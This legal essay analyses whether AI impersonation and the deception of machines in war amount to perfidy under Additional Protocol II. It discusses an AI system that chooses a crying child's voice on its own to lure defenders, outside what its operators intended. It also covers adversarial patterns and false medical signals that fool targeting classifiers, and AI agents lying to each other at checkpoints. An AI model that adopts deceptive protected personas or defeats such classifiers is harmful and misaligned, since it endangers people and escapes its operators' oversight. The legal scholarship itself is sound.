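Jackson fills the gap in Additional Protocol II, the treaty on civil wars, by inference. The treaty protects civilians, the wounded and medical staff, and forbids improper use of the emblems. He argues that armies cannot enforce these protections if fighters may exploit them to kill. He also relies on the first case of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, against Duško Tadić. The tribunal mentioned perfidy when it described how customary law had extended to internal conflicts. It also cited a Nigerian Supreme Court ruling that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations.

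Jackson concedes that he found few prosecutions under international law and no clear evidence that states regard themselves as bound. Civil wars also involve police work, in which plain clothes are normal. Even so, most authorities now accept that the ban on perfidy applies in civil wars. The Rome Statute's civil war version of the crime refers to a "combatant adversary". Combatant status does not formally exist in such wars, so a commentator on Case Matrix Network reads the phrase as covering anyone who fights for the other side. The online journal Just Security calls the question not entirely settled but favors the view that the ban applies.

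The journal was discussing the boat strike of 2 September 2025, which the Trump administration defends as part of a civil-war type of conflict with drug cartels. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had no military markings, carried its munitions inside the fuselage and flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the civilian paint to the news agency AP. The Pentagon did not describe the aircraft but said that every aircraft undergoes review for compliance with the law of armed conflict.

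Steven Lepper, a retired general and former senior Air Force lawyer, told the *New York Times* that the attack was a war crime by the standards of armed conflict if the paint hid the plane's military character and tricked the boat's crew into not fleeing or surrendering. The plane was broadcasting a military identity by radio, but several experts thought this made no difference because the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive the signal.

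Duke University's post argues that no one has shown an intent to betray. It reasons that a crew planning to pass as civilian would not transmit a military code, and it cites an earlier *New York Times* report in which a source said the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft. If they had, there was no false belief to exploit. The post also notes that smugglers fly civilian-looking planes of their own. Someone who mistakes a military aircraft for a smuggler's is wrong about whose side it is on, not about whether it has legal protection.

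Just Security agrees that the strike was not perfidy but considers it unlawful. In its view there was no armed conflict, so the rule on perfidy did not apply and the killings violated the right to life. Even if there had been a conflict, it argues, American forces had little need to make the crew feel safe, because they had already found the boat. It adds that the target may have been the drugs and the boat, while perfidy arguably requires an aim to kill or wound people.

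The known facts do not settle what the crew believed. The boat turned back after apparently seeing the plane, which suggests alarm, but any low-flying plane might alarm smugglers. After the first strike, two survivors appeared to wave at the aircraft, perhaps because they thought it might rescue them or because they were trying to surrender.

The evidence on intent is also incomplete. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the plane already had its civilian paint before the operation, and sources told ABC News, in *Painted plane used in 1st military strike in Caribbean was part of* (2026), that it came from a disguised fleet normally used for surveillance. So nobody seems to have painted it to deceive this crew, but the reasons for choosing it for the attack are not public.

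## Is it perfidy for an AI system to pose as a human in war?

The argument over the boat strike depended on what the people in the boat believed about the plane, and most cases of AI impersonation in war likewise depend on what the target believes. A soldier who mistakes a synthetic voice on his radio for a human one has been deceived, but Article 37 covers only false beliefs about legal protection.

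Posing as a human is a ruse if the AI system claims nothing more and breaks no other rule of IHL. Being human does not in itself protect someone from attack, since the other side may attack soldiers unless they are out of the fight or serve as medical or religious staff. A soldier who believes he is talking to a human therefore still doesn't know whether he must hold fire. He would need a further fact, for example that the speaker is a civilian or wants to surrender. The disguise becomes perfidious when the AI system poses as someone with legal protection and its operator uses an enemy's trust in that protection to kill, injure or capture him.

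One way to check this is to imagine a human agent telling the same lie. If an intelligence officer could lawfully tell it, Article 37 gives no reason to treat the machine differently. Disclosing that a system is a machine does not excuse perfidy either. Operators would commit perfidy if they got an openly driverless vehicle through a checkpoint by falsely claiming that it carried wounded people, then used it to kill the guards, even though they never pretended that anything was human.

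### Does an unknown voice count as a civilian?

The best objection to this argument comes from Article 50 of the same treaty, which says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian (text published by the University of Oslo). A soldier who hears an unknown voice behind a door must therefore treat the speaker as a civilian and hold fire. If he knew that the voice came from a loudspeaker, it would give him no reason to hold fire. On this view, passing for human does invite a belief about protection, because only a human can be presumed to be a civilian.

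However, the presumption applies only where there is doubt, and many wartime conversations leave little. A voice that gives orders on a brigade's radio network, using the right call signs, is presenting itself as an officer, and no listener would presume it to be a civilian's. The presumption also binds the attacker, whereas Article 37 requires the deceiver to do something that invites trust. If being unidentified were enough, almost any soldier who hid and then opened fire would be feigning civilian status, yet the treaty expressly allows camouflage.

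The objection is still partly right. A commander could put a loudspeaker in a flat, in a district where nearly everyone left is a civilian, and have an AI system answer soldiers' shouts in a frightened voice. The voice need not say "civilian", just as the two men who waved to the crew of the USS Cole didn't need to, because the soldiers would infer it from the setting. If the commander chose the setting for that reason, he has feigned civilian status, which is one of the treaty's examples of perfidy. So posing as human is a ruse unless the circumstances lead the listener to take "human" to mean "civilian" and the operator is counting on that.

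### False orders

The easiest case is an AI system posing as an invented enemy officer. Suppose it joins an enemy battalion's radio network as a staff captain who does not exist and sends a gun battery down a road that its own side is already shelling. Soldiers may die because they trusted the captain's authority, but he did not claim any legal protection from attack. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* points out that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding expert guide to the law on cyber operations, lists bogus orders in an enemy commander's name among permissible ruses. In the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett reach the same conclusion about a deepfaked commander who redirects troops or supplies.

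A faked order to surrender is a harder case. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The fake was crude and Zelensky quickly denied it, but Information Age's *Zelenskyy deepfake reflects new front in Ukraine conflict* treated it as the start of something larger. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reports that several synthetic videos of officials giving surrender instructions circulated between 2022 and 2024. It classes such a call as perfidy if it simulates protected status with intent to deceive.

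Article 37 does not support classifying the Zelensky video as perfidy. A soldier who obeys the fake president does so because the president commands the armed forces, not because of any legal protection the president may have. Intent to deceive is not enough to make the video perfidious, since every lawful ruse involves it too.

Soldiers who surrender do rely on IHL in another way, because they expect the enemy to spare them. An enemy who takes them prisoner and treats them properly has not betrayed that expectation, even though he used a deepfake to get them to surrender. If he shoots them as they come out, he has killed them by exploiting their belief that they were entitled to protection. The deepfake is then part of an act of perfidy, and the shooting also breaks the separate rule against attacking people who have surrendered.

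As in the Zelensky case, Jensen and Crockett's main example involves a fake video of the victims' own leader, but the legal result is different. A commander in the fictional Blue Republic receives a video in which his chief of defence staff says that the enemy has agreed to surrender and that Blue's forces must stand down to receive them. The enemy troops approach slowly, enter the city and attack. This is perfidy, as Jensen and Crockett say, because the video conveys that IHL protects the approaching troops, and Blue's soldiers hold fire for that reason. A persona with no legal protection can still falsely claim protection for others, so the test has to cover the message as well as the speaker.

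A deepfake of an enemy commander that is a lawful ruse under Article 37 could still break Article 39, which forbids using the enemy's uniforms and insignia to favour military operations. A video of a general usually shows both, unlike a cloned voice on the radio. It is unclear whether showing a picture of a uniform counts as using one, but on a literal reading it could.

### False romance

On 27 November 2026, 24 Канал's *Обіцяли побачення в обмін на позиції ЗСУ* (2026) reported that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had arrested a mobilised soldier from Lviv. According to the SBU, Russian intelligence officers used AI to generate photographs of several women and set up dating-site profiles for them. One of the women, who claimed to be a medic in Ukraine's National Guard, offered the soldier a date in exchange for the coordinates of his brigade near Sloviansk. He also photographed ammunition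 stores and places where vehicles were gathered.

The deception would not have been perfidy even if Russia had shelled the brigade. The soldier sent the information because he wanted to meet the woman. IHL protects medics, but she claimed to be on his side and he was not deciding whether to shoot her, so her protected status did not affect what he did. Gathering information under false pretences is espionage, which IHL permits. The lie would also have caused any deaths only indirectly, through an attack on a target that Russia could lawfully have struck regardless of how it found it.

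Ukraine uses the same method. *Inside Russian-Ukrainian Tinder espionage* (Lastovyria, 2026) describes a Russian military engineer who enjoyed showing off his anti-drone turrets online to an admirer, who then asked whom he worked with. In June the Chinese portal china.com reported, in *乌男特工扮寂寞主妇网恋俄指挥官 网络钓鱼行动揭秘* (2026), that Ukrainian intelligence personnel were using false identities to get Russian soldiers' locations, which were then used to guide drones and artillery. In both accounts Ukrainian servicemen or agents played the part, but having an AI system write the messages would not change the legal answer.

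An ambush would change the answer. *Fast kill but also long game* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that, according to the SBU, fake romances have killed six Ukrainian soldiers and the agency has stopped more than 50 attempts this year. Some of the correspondence went on for months. *Схеми «медових пасток» росіяни можуть реалізовувати і довгостроково* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the SBU's spokesman, Artem Dekhtiarenko, described three versions, which used AI-generated pictures, real women in occupied territory and, least often, women in territory that Ukraine controls. He did not say which version had led to the six deaths, so the deaths are not evidence that an AI persona has killed anyone.

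In one such ambush in January, a soldier in Zaporizhzhia went to meet a woman from a dating site and instead found a man, who stabbed him six times in the neck, chest, stomach and leg. According to the SBU's account in InternetUA's *Завербовані жінки понад 50 разів намагалися вбити військових на підставних побаченнях* (2026), the woman behind the fake profile was working for Russia's security service, the FSB.

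If the persona was a civilian and the attacker acted for Russia, the case comes close to the treaty's example of feigned civilian status. The soldier walked up to a stranger he took to be harmless, and the attacker used that belief almost at once. A defence lawyer would answer that the soldier came for romance and never thought about IHL, but the sailors on the Cole were probably not thinking about it either when they let a small boat come alongside, and American prosecutors still charged perfidy. The defence would be much stronger if the persona had been a fellow soldier, because nobody would have pretended to be a civilian.

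### False civilians, medics and envoys

An AI system could also pose as a civilian asking for rescue. A synthetic voice could beg in the local dialect from a cellar until a patrol comes within range of a hidden gun. The soldiers hold fire and leave cover because they think they have found someone the law requires them to protect. If the gun kills or wounds them, the attack is perfidy.

AI makes this trick easier to repeat. In the Lieber Institute's article on AI-on-AI perfidy, White, Kwik and Velenczei observe that the number of people willing to take part limits human perfidy, whereas a force can copy a successful deception across a whole fleet of machines. If a force put a machine imitating a human voice in each of forty cellars, soldiers who had lost friends at three of them would be reluctant to approach a fourth, whoever was inside.

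If the voice in the cellar only delays the patrol for an hour and nobody gets hurt, Article 37 does not apply, and neither does Article 38, since a voice is not an emblem or a flag. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the present law fails in its purpose of stopping malignant uses of IHL's protections. The voice that only delays a patrol is a good example of a use the law misses.

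Posing as a medic is perfidy under the same conditions. Suppose a synthetic voice asks a checkpoint to let through an ambulance with two wounded men, and the vehicle turns out to carry an assault team that shoots the guards. This violates Article 37 even if the team displays no emblem, because medical staff and the wounded are protected without one. If the attack fails, a system that transmitted an official medical radio signal would still have violated Article 38, which covers signals that the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol provide for. A system that merely said "I'm a medic" probably would not have.

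Völkerrechtsblog gives an example in which the victims believe they themselves are safe. One side makes a deepfake of an ICRC representative inviting both armies to peace talks, then attacks the other side's delegates on the road. Völkerrechtsblog considers this clearly perfidious. The delegates set out only because they trusted a neutral organisation's invitation and expected the enemy to spare them on the way.

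### A machine that offers to accept surrender

A soldier trapped in a trench hears an enemy officer on a drone's loudspeaker telling him to leave his rifle, raise his hands and follow the drone. The soldier may well trust a human officer more readily than a computer, so the force using the drone has a reason to give its AI system a name and a rank.

If troops are waiting to take the man prisoner and do so, there is no perfidy, because the promise of protection was true and the lie was only about who was speaking. The impersonation may even have saved his life. If the offer was meant to bring him into the open so that a second drone could kill him, it is the treaty's other form of perfidy, in which the victim believes he is entitled to protection. As with the deepfaked president, the answer depends on what happens to the man who believes the message.

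A careless offer is harder to judge. Perhaps no troops are near enough to take the soldier in, and another unit's drone kills him while he stands in a field with his hands up. The people who made the offer did not intend to betray him, so this is hard to call perfidy. The killing could still break Article 41, which forbids attacking a person whom the attacker should recognise as having surrendered. A force that lets a machine make such offers therefore needs a way to keep them, including a way to signal its own drones.

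### Armed forces and AI personas

The Russian dating profiles are among the best-documented uses of AI personas against soldiers, though the account comes from the SBU, the security service of one side in the war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* studies suspected and real deepfakes in Sudan's civil war, where voice cloning has also appeared. The United States has been open about wanting such tools. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) described Ghost Machine, an Army system that could clone a voice from 30 seconds to a minute of audio if the hardware was good enough. A soldier could in theory use it to persuade the enemy that their commander had been captured, which would be a ruse.

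A July 2025 report from the research organisation RAND went further, saying in a passage quoted by The Sociable that a tactical team may want to mimic an enemy commander to get his troops to surrender. The Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* says the report urged the Defense Department to acquire generative AI quickly, under central oversight. Soldier Systems Daily describes a small psychological operations team that tried out AI-driven content creation and battlefield deception tools while working with battalions of the 82nd Airborne Division during a training rotation.

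In August 2025, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) described the most ambitious plan, a list of technologies that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted teams of AI agents with specialised roles to increase the scale of its influence operations overseas. The software was meant to read online posts, reply to them, suppress opposing arguments, and study critics' profiles to write messages aimed at them individually. The command also wanted deepfakes for offensive use. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, said its AI tools require human oversight and decision-making and its online operations do not target Americans. The document does not show that the command had used any of the technologies it wanted. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, doubted that the approach would work, telling The Intercept that AI tends to make such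 campaigns "stupider, not more effective".

Most of this is outside Article 37, because the targets are foreign publics rather than enemy fighters and the aim is to change opinions. Andrew Lohn, a former US National Security Council official, said he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers were misled about the time and direction of a raid. A persona that argues with civilians is different, and there is little law on it. Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, explains that armies must take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, but he describes this as a duty of due diligence, which requires commanders to consider the harm and reduce it where feasible.

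The law also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, but lawyers disagree about the rule's scope. Jensen and Crockett think a fake video warning of an imminent nuclear attack could violate it. A post on Völkerrechtsblog concludes that a very similar deepfake would be lawful under the Tallinn Manual, which treats false news as an attack only if death, injury or physical damage is foreseeable, and not if it would cause only panic.

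### When the system chooses the disguise

According to the Special Operations document, the online world moves too fast for military personnel to keep up. A system meant to act faster than its operators can follow will make some choices they never see, including what to pretend to be.

Perfidy requires an intent to betray, and lawyers look for that intent in people. White, Kwik and Velenczei analyze only bad faith by a system's designers or operators. An operator who tells a system to pose as a medic so that his troops can shoot the guards clearly has the intent. So does one who gave no such instruction but learns from the logs that the system has been posing as a medic, sees that guards are dying as a result, and leaves it running.

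Now suppose that nobody knew what the system was doing. A unit tells it to draw the defenders out of a building. The system tries different voices, finds that a crying child's works best, and uses it. Soldiers outside, who don't know why the defenders are coming out, shoot those who come to help. The defenders die because they believe they have to protect a civilian, but no person intended to betray that belief. Kwik and Wiese's network agent that disguises itself as the ICRC is the cyber equivalent.

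On the usual reading of Article 37, this is not perfidy. The Lieber Institute article leaves open whether it should count as perfidy if the operator could have foreseen the tactic or was reckless about it. It also warns that a state could describe a deliberate deception as an unforeseen by-product of machine learning. Investigators would probably need access to the system and its design history to test such a claim, and a state at war is unlikely to give them that access.

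A recklessness standard would fit the purpose of the rule, because soldiers whose comrade is killed answering a fake call for help will be less likely to trust real ones, whether a person or the system chose the voice. It would not fit the treaty's wording, which says "with intent to betray". Article 38 is more useful in one respect, because its ban on improper use of the red cross does not include the word "deliberately". A state would find it harder to plead ignorance if its system displayed a red cross without being instructed to than if the system imitated a child.

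Before any of this happens, Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The *White Paper on the Need to Strengthen International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by a group of experts convened in Cleveland, stresses that AI systems and data can be part of new weapons, means or methods and so fall under this duty.

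A serious review of a system that adopts personas would test its behavior as well as read the instructions its operators intend to give. The reviewers could set it goals like clearing the building, let it choose its own tactics in simulation, and record whom it pretended to be. They could then block the protected personas or limit the system to a fixed list of characters. If they saw it pose as the crying child and the state deployed it unchanged, the state could no longer call the tactic unforeseen. If the state held no review, it would have violated Article 36 even if the system never deceived anyone.

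The duty has weaknesses. States review their own weapons, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the results. A system that keeps learning in the field may discover the trick after passing its review. An army might also argue that software for chatting with enemy soldiers is a communications tool and not a means of warfare, though that would be hard to maintain once the chats were leading soldiers into an ambush. The United States is not bound by Article 36, because it never joined AP I.

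### Proposals for reform

Several writers in 2025 proposed changes to the law, mostly to protect civilians. In *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*, Wofford proposes prohibiting information operations that are directed at civilians and threaten their survival, if they are excessive relative to the expected military benefit. Wofford's example is Russian disinformation about evacuation times and routes, which endangered Ukrainian civilians. The prohibition would cover an AI persona that posed as a town official and gave out false routes.

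The weak point in Wofford's proposal is the word "excessive". Under the ordinary proportionality rule, an attacker weighs civilian harm against a concrete and direct military advantage. Wofford would also let a belligerent count political benefits such as international support. It is hard to see how such benefits could justify sending families down a road under fire. An absolute ban on false safety information would also be simpler to apply.

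In an article summarised in the Digital Justice Center's *New Publication Alert!*, Dominika Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska and Nadiya Kostyuk use the war in Ukraine as a case study and propose that regional and international law recognise a right to cognitive liberty. This would treat manipulating a person's mind as a wrong even when it caused no physical harm. But if the right protected soldiers as fully as civilians, it would conflict with the permission for ruses, which are meant to manipulate what the enemy thinks.

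Most of the Cleveland experts did not want a new treaty in the near future, although they supported new law on autonomous weapons. Some feared that negotiations would give states a chance to weaken the existing Geneva Conventions. Many preferred non-binding manuals and updated ICRC commentaries. These would suit AI impersonation in war reasonably well, because the existing rule already resolves most of the six cases and the uncertainty is mostly about a few issues, such as implied civilian status and tactics that nobody ordered.

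Governments have shown little interest in doing even this much. Gooden, in *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict*, examines the final report of a United Nations working group on digital security, which states adopted by consensus in July 2025. The report reaffirmed that international law applies but did little to explain how. Of the 42 states that had published their views on the law of cyber operations, only seven directly addressed disinformation. They discussed it as interference in another state's affairs or as a human rights matter, not as a method of warfare.

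Other proposals rely on technology. Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation* calls for an international agreement on disclosing synthetic media. Armies would have little reason to accept one that covered ruses, since a deepfaked order labelled as synthetic would not deceive the enemy. *Verifiable Provenance* suggests that governments sign their official messages cryptographically, so that they could issue a verifiable denial within minutes of a fake surrender order. This needs no cooperation from the enemy, and it would have helped against the Zelensky video. It would not help a patrol outside a cellar tell a trapped civilian from an AI posing as one, because the civilian would have no signature either.

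## Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Soldiers outside a cellar have beliefs about who is inside, so a synthetic voice can fool them in the ordinary sense. Armies are beginning to give software part of the soldiers' job. If a system distinguishes military from medical vehicles and holds fire on the medical ones, an enemy can get past it with a false signal that no person sees or hears.

Perfidy still requires that someone be killed, injured or captured, so according to CCDCOE an operation whose effects stay in cyberspace is not perfidy. Lawyers disagree about whether it is perfidy when a false claim to protection deceives only a machine and a person dies as a result.

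### The commander with a pacemaker

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 discusses a hypothetical enemy commander who has a pacemaker. Attackers write malware to disrupt the pacemaker and cause a heart attack, and they make it identify itself as coming from a legitimate medical source. The enemy's computer network accepts the malware, which then causes the heart attack. Nobody on the commander's side reads a message or makes a decision.

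The experts disagreed about whether this was perfidy. Price reports that the majority thought it was, which means that an attacker can betray the confidence of a computer system. The others held that "confidence presupposes human involvement", so in their view a trick that changes what a machine does without changing what any person perceives falls outside the rule.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* considers the same question for an insulin pump. Attackers pose as a medical provider to take over the pump's remote control, then kill a commander with an overdose. They clearly faked a medical identity and caused a death, but the analysis doesn't settle whether this was perfidy, because that depends on whether the "confidence" betrayed must be a human's.

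### Price's case for human trust

Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, changes the malware's disguise to a routine software update from the pacemaker's civilian manufacturer. In this version, several senior officials die. Price argues that the killings are not perfidy, first because of the treaty's wording.

Article 37 refers to an adversary who comes to "believe" something about legal protection. An adversary may be one soldier or a whole army, but in Price's reading it always consists of people, because an object cannot be killed or injured and is seized rather than captured. The American rule for military commissions and the International Criminal Court's elements both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price says computers process information but do not judge whether the law protects anyone, a judgment that belongs to the commander.

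The point about killing and capturing is weak, because those words describe who must be harmed, and in the pacemaker case a human is harmed. The words "confidence" and "believe" support Price's view much more strongly. The phrase "one or more persons" is a particular obstacle to criminal prosecution, because judges at the International Criminal Court must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly.

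Price also argues that states should not extend the rule, partly because the law already protects computer systems as objects. Armies must respect the systems of medical units, may not attack systems that are not military objectives, and may not cause excessive civilian harm when they attack those that are. These rules indirectly protect the patients and civilians who depend on the systems.

Price objects on practical grounds, expecting armies to ignore a rule that made it perfidy to cause a computer to treat hostile code as civilian. Private companies own and operate more than 90 per cent of the networks that make up cyberspace, so malware has to resemble the civilian code around it to stay hidden. The rule would therefore cover most cyber weapons that can kill.

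Price compares the security of military computers to that of passwords. A force may use the enemy's passwords but generally may not fight in the enemy's uniform. An army can keep a password secret and change it often, but a uniform has to be visible to work. Price thinks armies should likewise guard their own computers rather than rely on the law of war to protect them.

Price's argument looks weakest when the pacemaker needs its owner's permission to update. If the owner must tap "accept" on a phone and does so because he trusts the manufacturer, the attackers have deceived a human, and Price accepts that the killing is perfidy. Under Price's argument, the killing is not perfidy if the device updates itself, or if the malware first turns off the permission request. An attacker can therefore stay within the rule by taking away the victim's chance to refuse.

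Price admits that this looks arbitrary, but replies that the rule exists to punish a certain kind of deception. The officials were lawful targets, and if nobody was deceived, their deaths do not reduce people's trust in each other's messages. That is a fair answer for a pacemaker, which never decides whether to spare anyone, but it is much less convincing for a weapon that makes that decision.

### Can an AI system believe anything?

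Price described software that accepts an update because the update meets a fixed set of conditions. In 2025, Velenczei considered more capable systems, including ones that learn from examples, and reached a similar conclusion. She discussed a scenario by the legal scholar William Boothby in which an autonomous weapon holds fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy falsely raises one to attack. The enemy has invited confidence, but Velenczei doubts that the weapon can have confidence.

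Her reason is that the law has generally understood belief, confidence and trust as mental states of a conscious being. She cites researchers who think AI comes close to some parts of believing, such as forming an expectation from a recurring pattern, but who conclude that today's systems cannot form beliefs. She also stresses that AI lacks empathy and an intuitive grasp of context. She therefore thinks an autonomous system has very limited capacity, if any, to be deceived under Article 37. She notes an emerging debate about whether the law should treat a machine's decision-making as a form of belief.

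Empathy seems to be the wrong test. A sentry may let an ambulance through because his orders require it, without feeling anything for the wounded. If the ambulance carries gunmen, they have still deceived him.

Whether a machine can hold beliefs is a harder question, but belief would make an awkward legal test for machines. The legality of an attack would depend on whether the enemy's software has a mind, and the attacker would have to decide that without ever having examined it. The charge over the USS Cole suggests that the law depends little on a human victim's thoughts either.

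### The convoy and functional reliance

In June 2026 Velenczei joined White and Kwik in arguing that a machine's response to a false signal can be enough. Their Lieber Institute article starts from the false medical convoy described earlier, which got past the defenders' AI systems and then attacked. They call this "AI-to-AI perfidy" and define it by four requirements:

1. The attacker simulates a protected cue, such as a digital identifier or an electromagnetic signature.
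2. The deception is designed to exploit the way the enemy's AI system recognises things, whether or not it would also fool a person.
3. The enemy's system complies with the law in response, for instance by withholding fire.
4. The attacker exploits that compliance to harm people.

According to the article, a human pilot already commits perfidy if he broadcasts protected signals to get past an automated air defence and then kills people with his bombs. Replacing the pilot with a machine should not make the attack lawful.

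White, Kwik and Velenczei interpret the third requirement as functional reliance, meaning that a machine relies on a signal if the signal makes it hold back an otherwise lawful attack, regardless of what, if anything, it believes. They argue that this follows from the rule's purpose, which is to keep signals of protection reliable enough for armies to show restraint. An army that delegates the decision to hold fire is still making that decision, so they treat the machine as an extension of the people who use it.

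In 2025 Velenczei thought it close to impossible to deceive an autonomous system in the legal sense, but the joint article concludes that deliberate AI-to-AI perfidy "fits comfortably" within Article 37. Kwik's position also changed. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) considered treating the machine as an extension of its user's will but preferred the view that machines cannot be fooled, because they only execute their programming. This was a preliminary thought in an article mainly about something else. The joint article does not discuss either change.

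Functional reliance does not support the Tallinn majority's position. A pacemaker that installs a false update checks who sent it, but that check does not depend on the law of war, and the pacemaker is not holding back an attack. The test under which the convoy is perfidious therefore seems to exclude the pacemaker killing.

The same narrow scope resolves most of Price's worry about cyber operations. Security software that lets disguised code run does so for reasons other than IHL protection, so ordinary malware would not become perfidious. Price is right that calling a pacemaker's response "confidence" stretches the word considerably. It is less of a stretch for a weapon whose designers programmed it not to shoot anything it classifies as "medical."

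### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei base much of their argument on what they call a compliance paradox. IHL requires armies to distinguish protected people and things from lawful targets, so an army that uses automated weapons should program them to recognise ambulances and hold fire. The more faithfully it does so, the more predictable the weapons become. An enemy can probe them, learn which signals make them hold fire, and imitate those signals.

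If the law allowed armies to deceive machines with false signs of protection, the army that had programmed its weapons most carefully would lose the most soldiers. It would then have a reason to make its weapons less responsive to those signs, which would put real ambulances in greater danger. Human soldiers deceived in this way face the same pressure.

Boothby has suggested that machines may be harder to exploit because they feel nothing at the sight of wounded men or frightened faces. The Lieber Institute article accepts that this has some force, but replies that machines are vulnerable because they follow rules consistently. A tired sentry might search one ambulance and wave through the next, but a machine that reliably applies the rule will respond the same way each time. An attacker who has found a signal that works can therefore expect it to work again.

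Price saw this danger too. If soldiers are allowed to wear stickers that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross, armies might avoid weapons that are better than people at telling civilians from fighters, or might loosen the weapons' standards. Price would widen the ban on misusing emblems to cover images intended to look like an emblem to a machine.

That would have advantages, because the emblem rule requires no belief and no death, so a court would not have to consider what a machine can think. But the rule protects only recognised signs. A robot that imitates the movements of a wounded man would display no emblem, and neither would a robot that a weapon mistakes for a civilian. Functional reliance would cover both cases.

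The paradox concerns incentives, so it cannot by itself show that the treaty's words already apply to machines. An army whose enemy cheats must still spare real ambulances, so any loosening of its weapons' targeting standards might be illegal. But the army could set its weapons to give somewhat less weight to signs of protected status without clearly breaking a rule, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

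### Patterns that mean nothing to people

False transponder codes resemble a false flag because they imitate a signal with an agreed meaning, but an attacker may not need such a signal to deceive a machine. Many AI systems recognise objects with a classifier, a program that sorts what it detects into categories such as "tank" or "ambulance". Developers usually train it on thousands of labelled examples rather than writing down what a tank looks like, so it learns whatever features best predict the labels, including some that no person would notice or think relevant.

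An adversarial input exploits those features. Someone alters an object, image or signal so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, often without changing how it appears to people. Kwik describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle in 2017 that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they turned it around. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in a broadcast on a roadside television screen, which made passing Tesla cars switch on their windscreen wipers. Neither group needed control of the system it misled.

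The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, applies this to an autonomous tank. Soldiers could wear patches that stop the tank from detecting them, or sunglasses that make it label them as ICRC staff. In both cases the tank holds fire and the soldiers can walk up and destroy it.

A pattern on a pair of sunglasses probably does not "invite confidence" as a red cross does. A red cross works because states agreed on its meaning, so anyone who displays one is making a claim to the enemy. The pattern has no agreed meaning and works only because of how a particular model learned. In that respect, wearing it is more like jamming a radar than lying.

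White, Kwik and Velenczei give more weight to the attacker's intent. They imagine a system that broadcasts seemingly random noise, which the enemy's AI identifies as a medical convoy. If the attacker designed the noise for that purpose and then exploits the restraint it produces, they consider the wrong comparable to displaying a false emblem.

The effect on genuine ambulances gives some support to each side. When an enemy abuses the red cross, soldiers come to doubt every red cross, including those that ambulances depend on. No ambulance carries the pattern from the sunglasses, so an army that discovers the pattern could retrain its classifier and go on trusting real emblems. But an army that never finds it may know only that vehicles its system labelled "medical" have killed its troops, which gives it a reason to distrust the label. A meaningless pattern can therefore do the same damage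 as a false red cross while it remains hidden.

The attacker's purpose also matters. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, distinguish deliberately inviting confidence about legal status from trying to profit from the enemy's failure to notice something. They consider an underwater drone shaped like a fish closer to lawful camouflage than to perfidy if the enemy ignores it because it looks harmless. Patches that make soldiers invisible to a tank are like the fish. But a soldier who wears sunglasses designed to produce the label "ICRC" is making a claim about legal status, even though only the tank can read it.

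The people who make the sunglasses might not know which claim they are making, because they cannot normally see the tank's labels and may learn only that it does not fire at anyone who wears them. Kwik points out that an intent to abuse IHL is easier to establish when the makers set out to produce a protected label. If they had tested the sunglasses on a captured tank and read its output, they could hardly claim not to know the label. Otherwise, whether the same sunglasses are perfidious or lawful might depend on what their makers knew.

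### When AI agents deceive each other

The disagreement matters most when no person helps decide to hold fire. Price accepts that the deceived person need not be the one who dies. In an example Price takes from the Tallinn Manual, an officer receives an email falsely offering surrender and sends a unit to accept it, and the enemy ambushes the unit. The unit's members may never have heard of the email. By the same reasoning, an officer who sees "medical convoy" on a screen and tells his troops to hold fire supplies the human belief that Article 37 requires, even if an AI system produced the label. Velenczei's 2025 post and Kwik's 2024 article also treat perfidy as easier to establish when the deception reaches a human operator.

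Suppose an AI agent controls the guns at a checkpoint and exchanges messages with approaching vehicles. An enemy AI agent, following its operators' instructions, lies to it about a convoy that carries weapons. In every row of the table except the last, the convoy kills guards.

| What the enemy agent claims | If only human confidence counts | If functional reliance is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The convoy is medical, and the checkpoint's agent holds fire by itself | Not perfidy, though a false official medical signal violates Article 38 | Perfidy |
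| The convoy is medical, and an officer who sees the claim orders the guns to hold fire | Perfidy | Perfidy |
| The convoy belongs to the defenders' own army | Not perfidy | Not perfidy |
| The convoy is medical, but the attack destroys only machines | Article 37 not violated | Article 37 not violated |

In the third row, the convoy is treated like a soldier in enemy uniform, who passes for a friend but claims no legal protection. CCDCOE reaches the same conclusion about a hacked force-tracking system in which the attackers swap the two armies' symbols, though lawyers disagree about whether the swap misuses the enemy's emblems.

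Pretending to be human can also work differently on a machine than on a soldier. Engineers might turn Article 50's presumption of civilian status into an instruction for an autonomous weapon to hold fire on any human figure it cannot identify as a combatant. A robot would then be safe from the weapon just by imitating a person's shape and body heat. A soldier might notice that the figure was walking out of an enemy trench, but the weapon might not take that into account.

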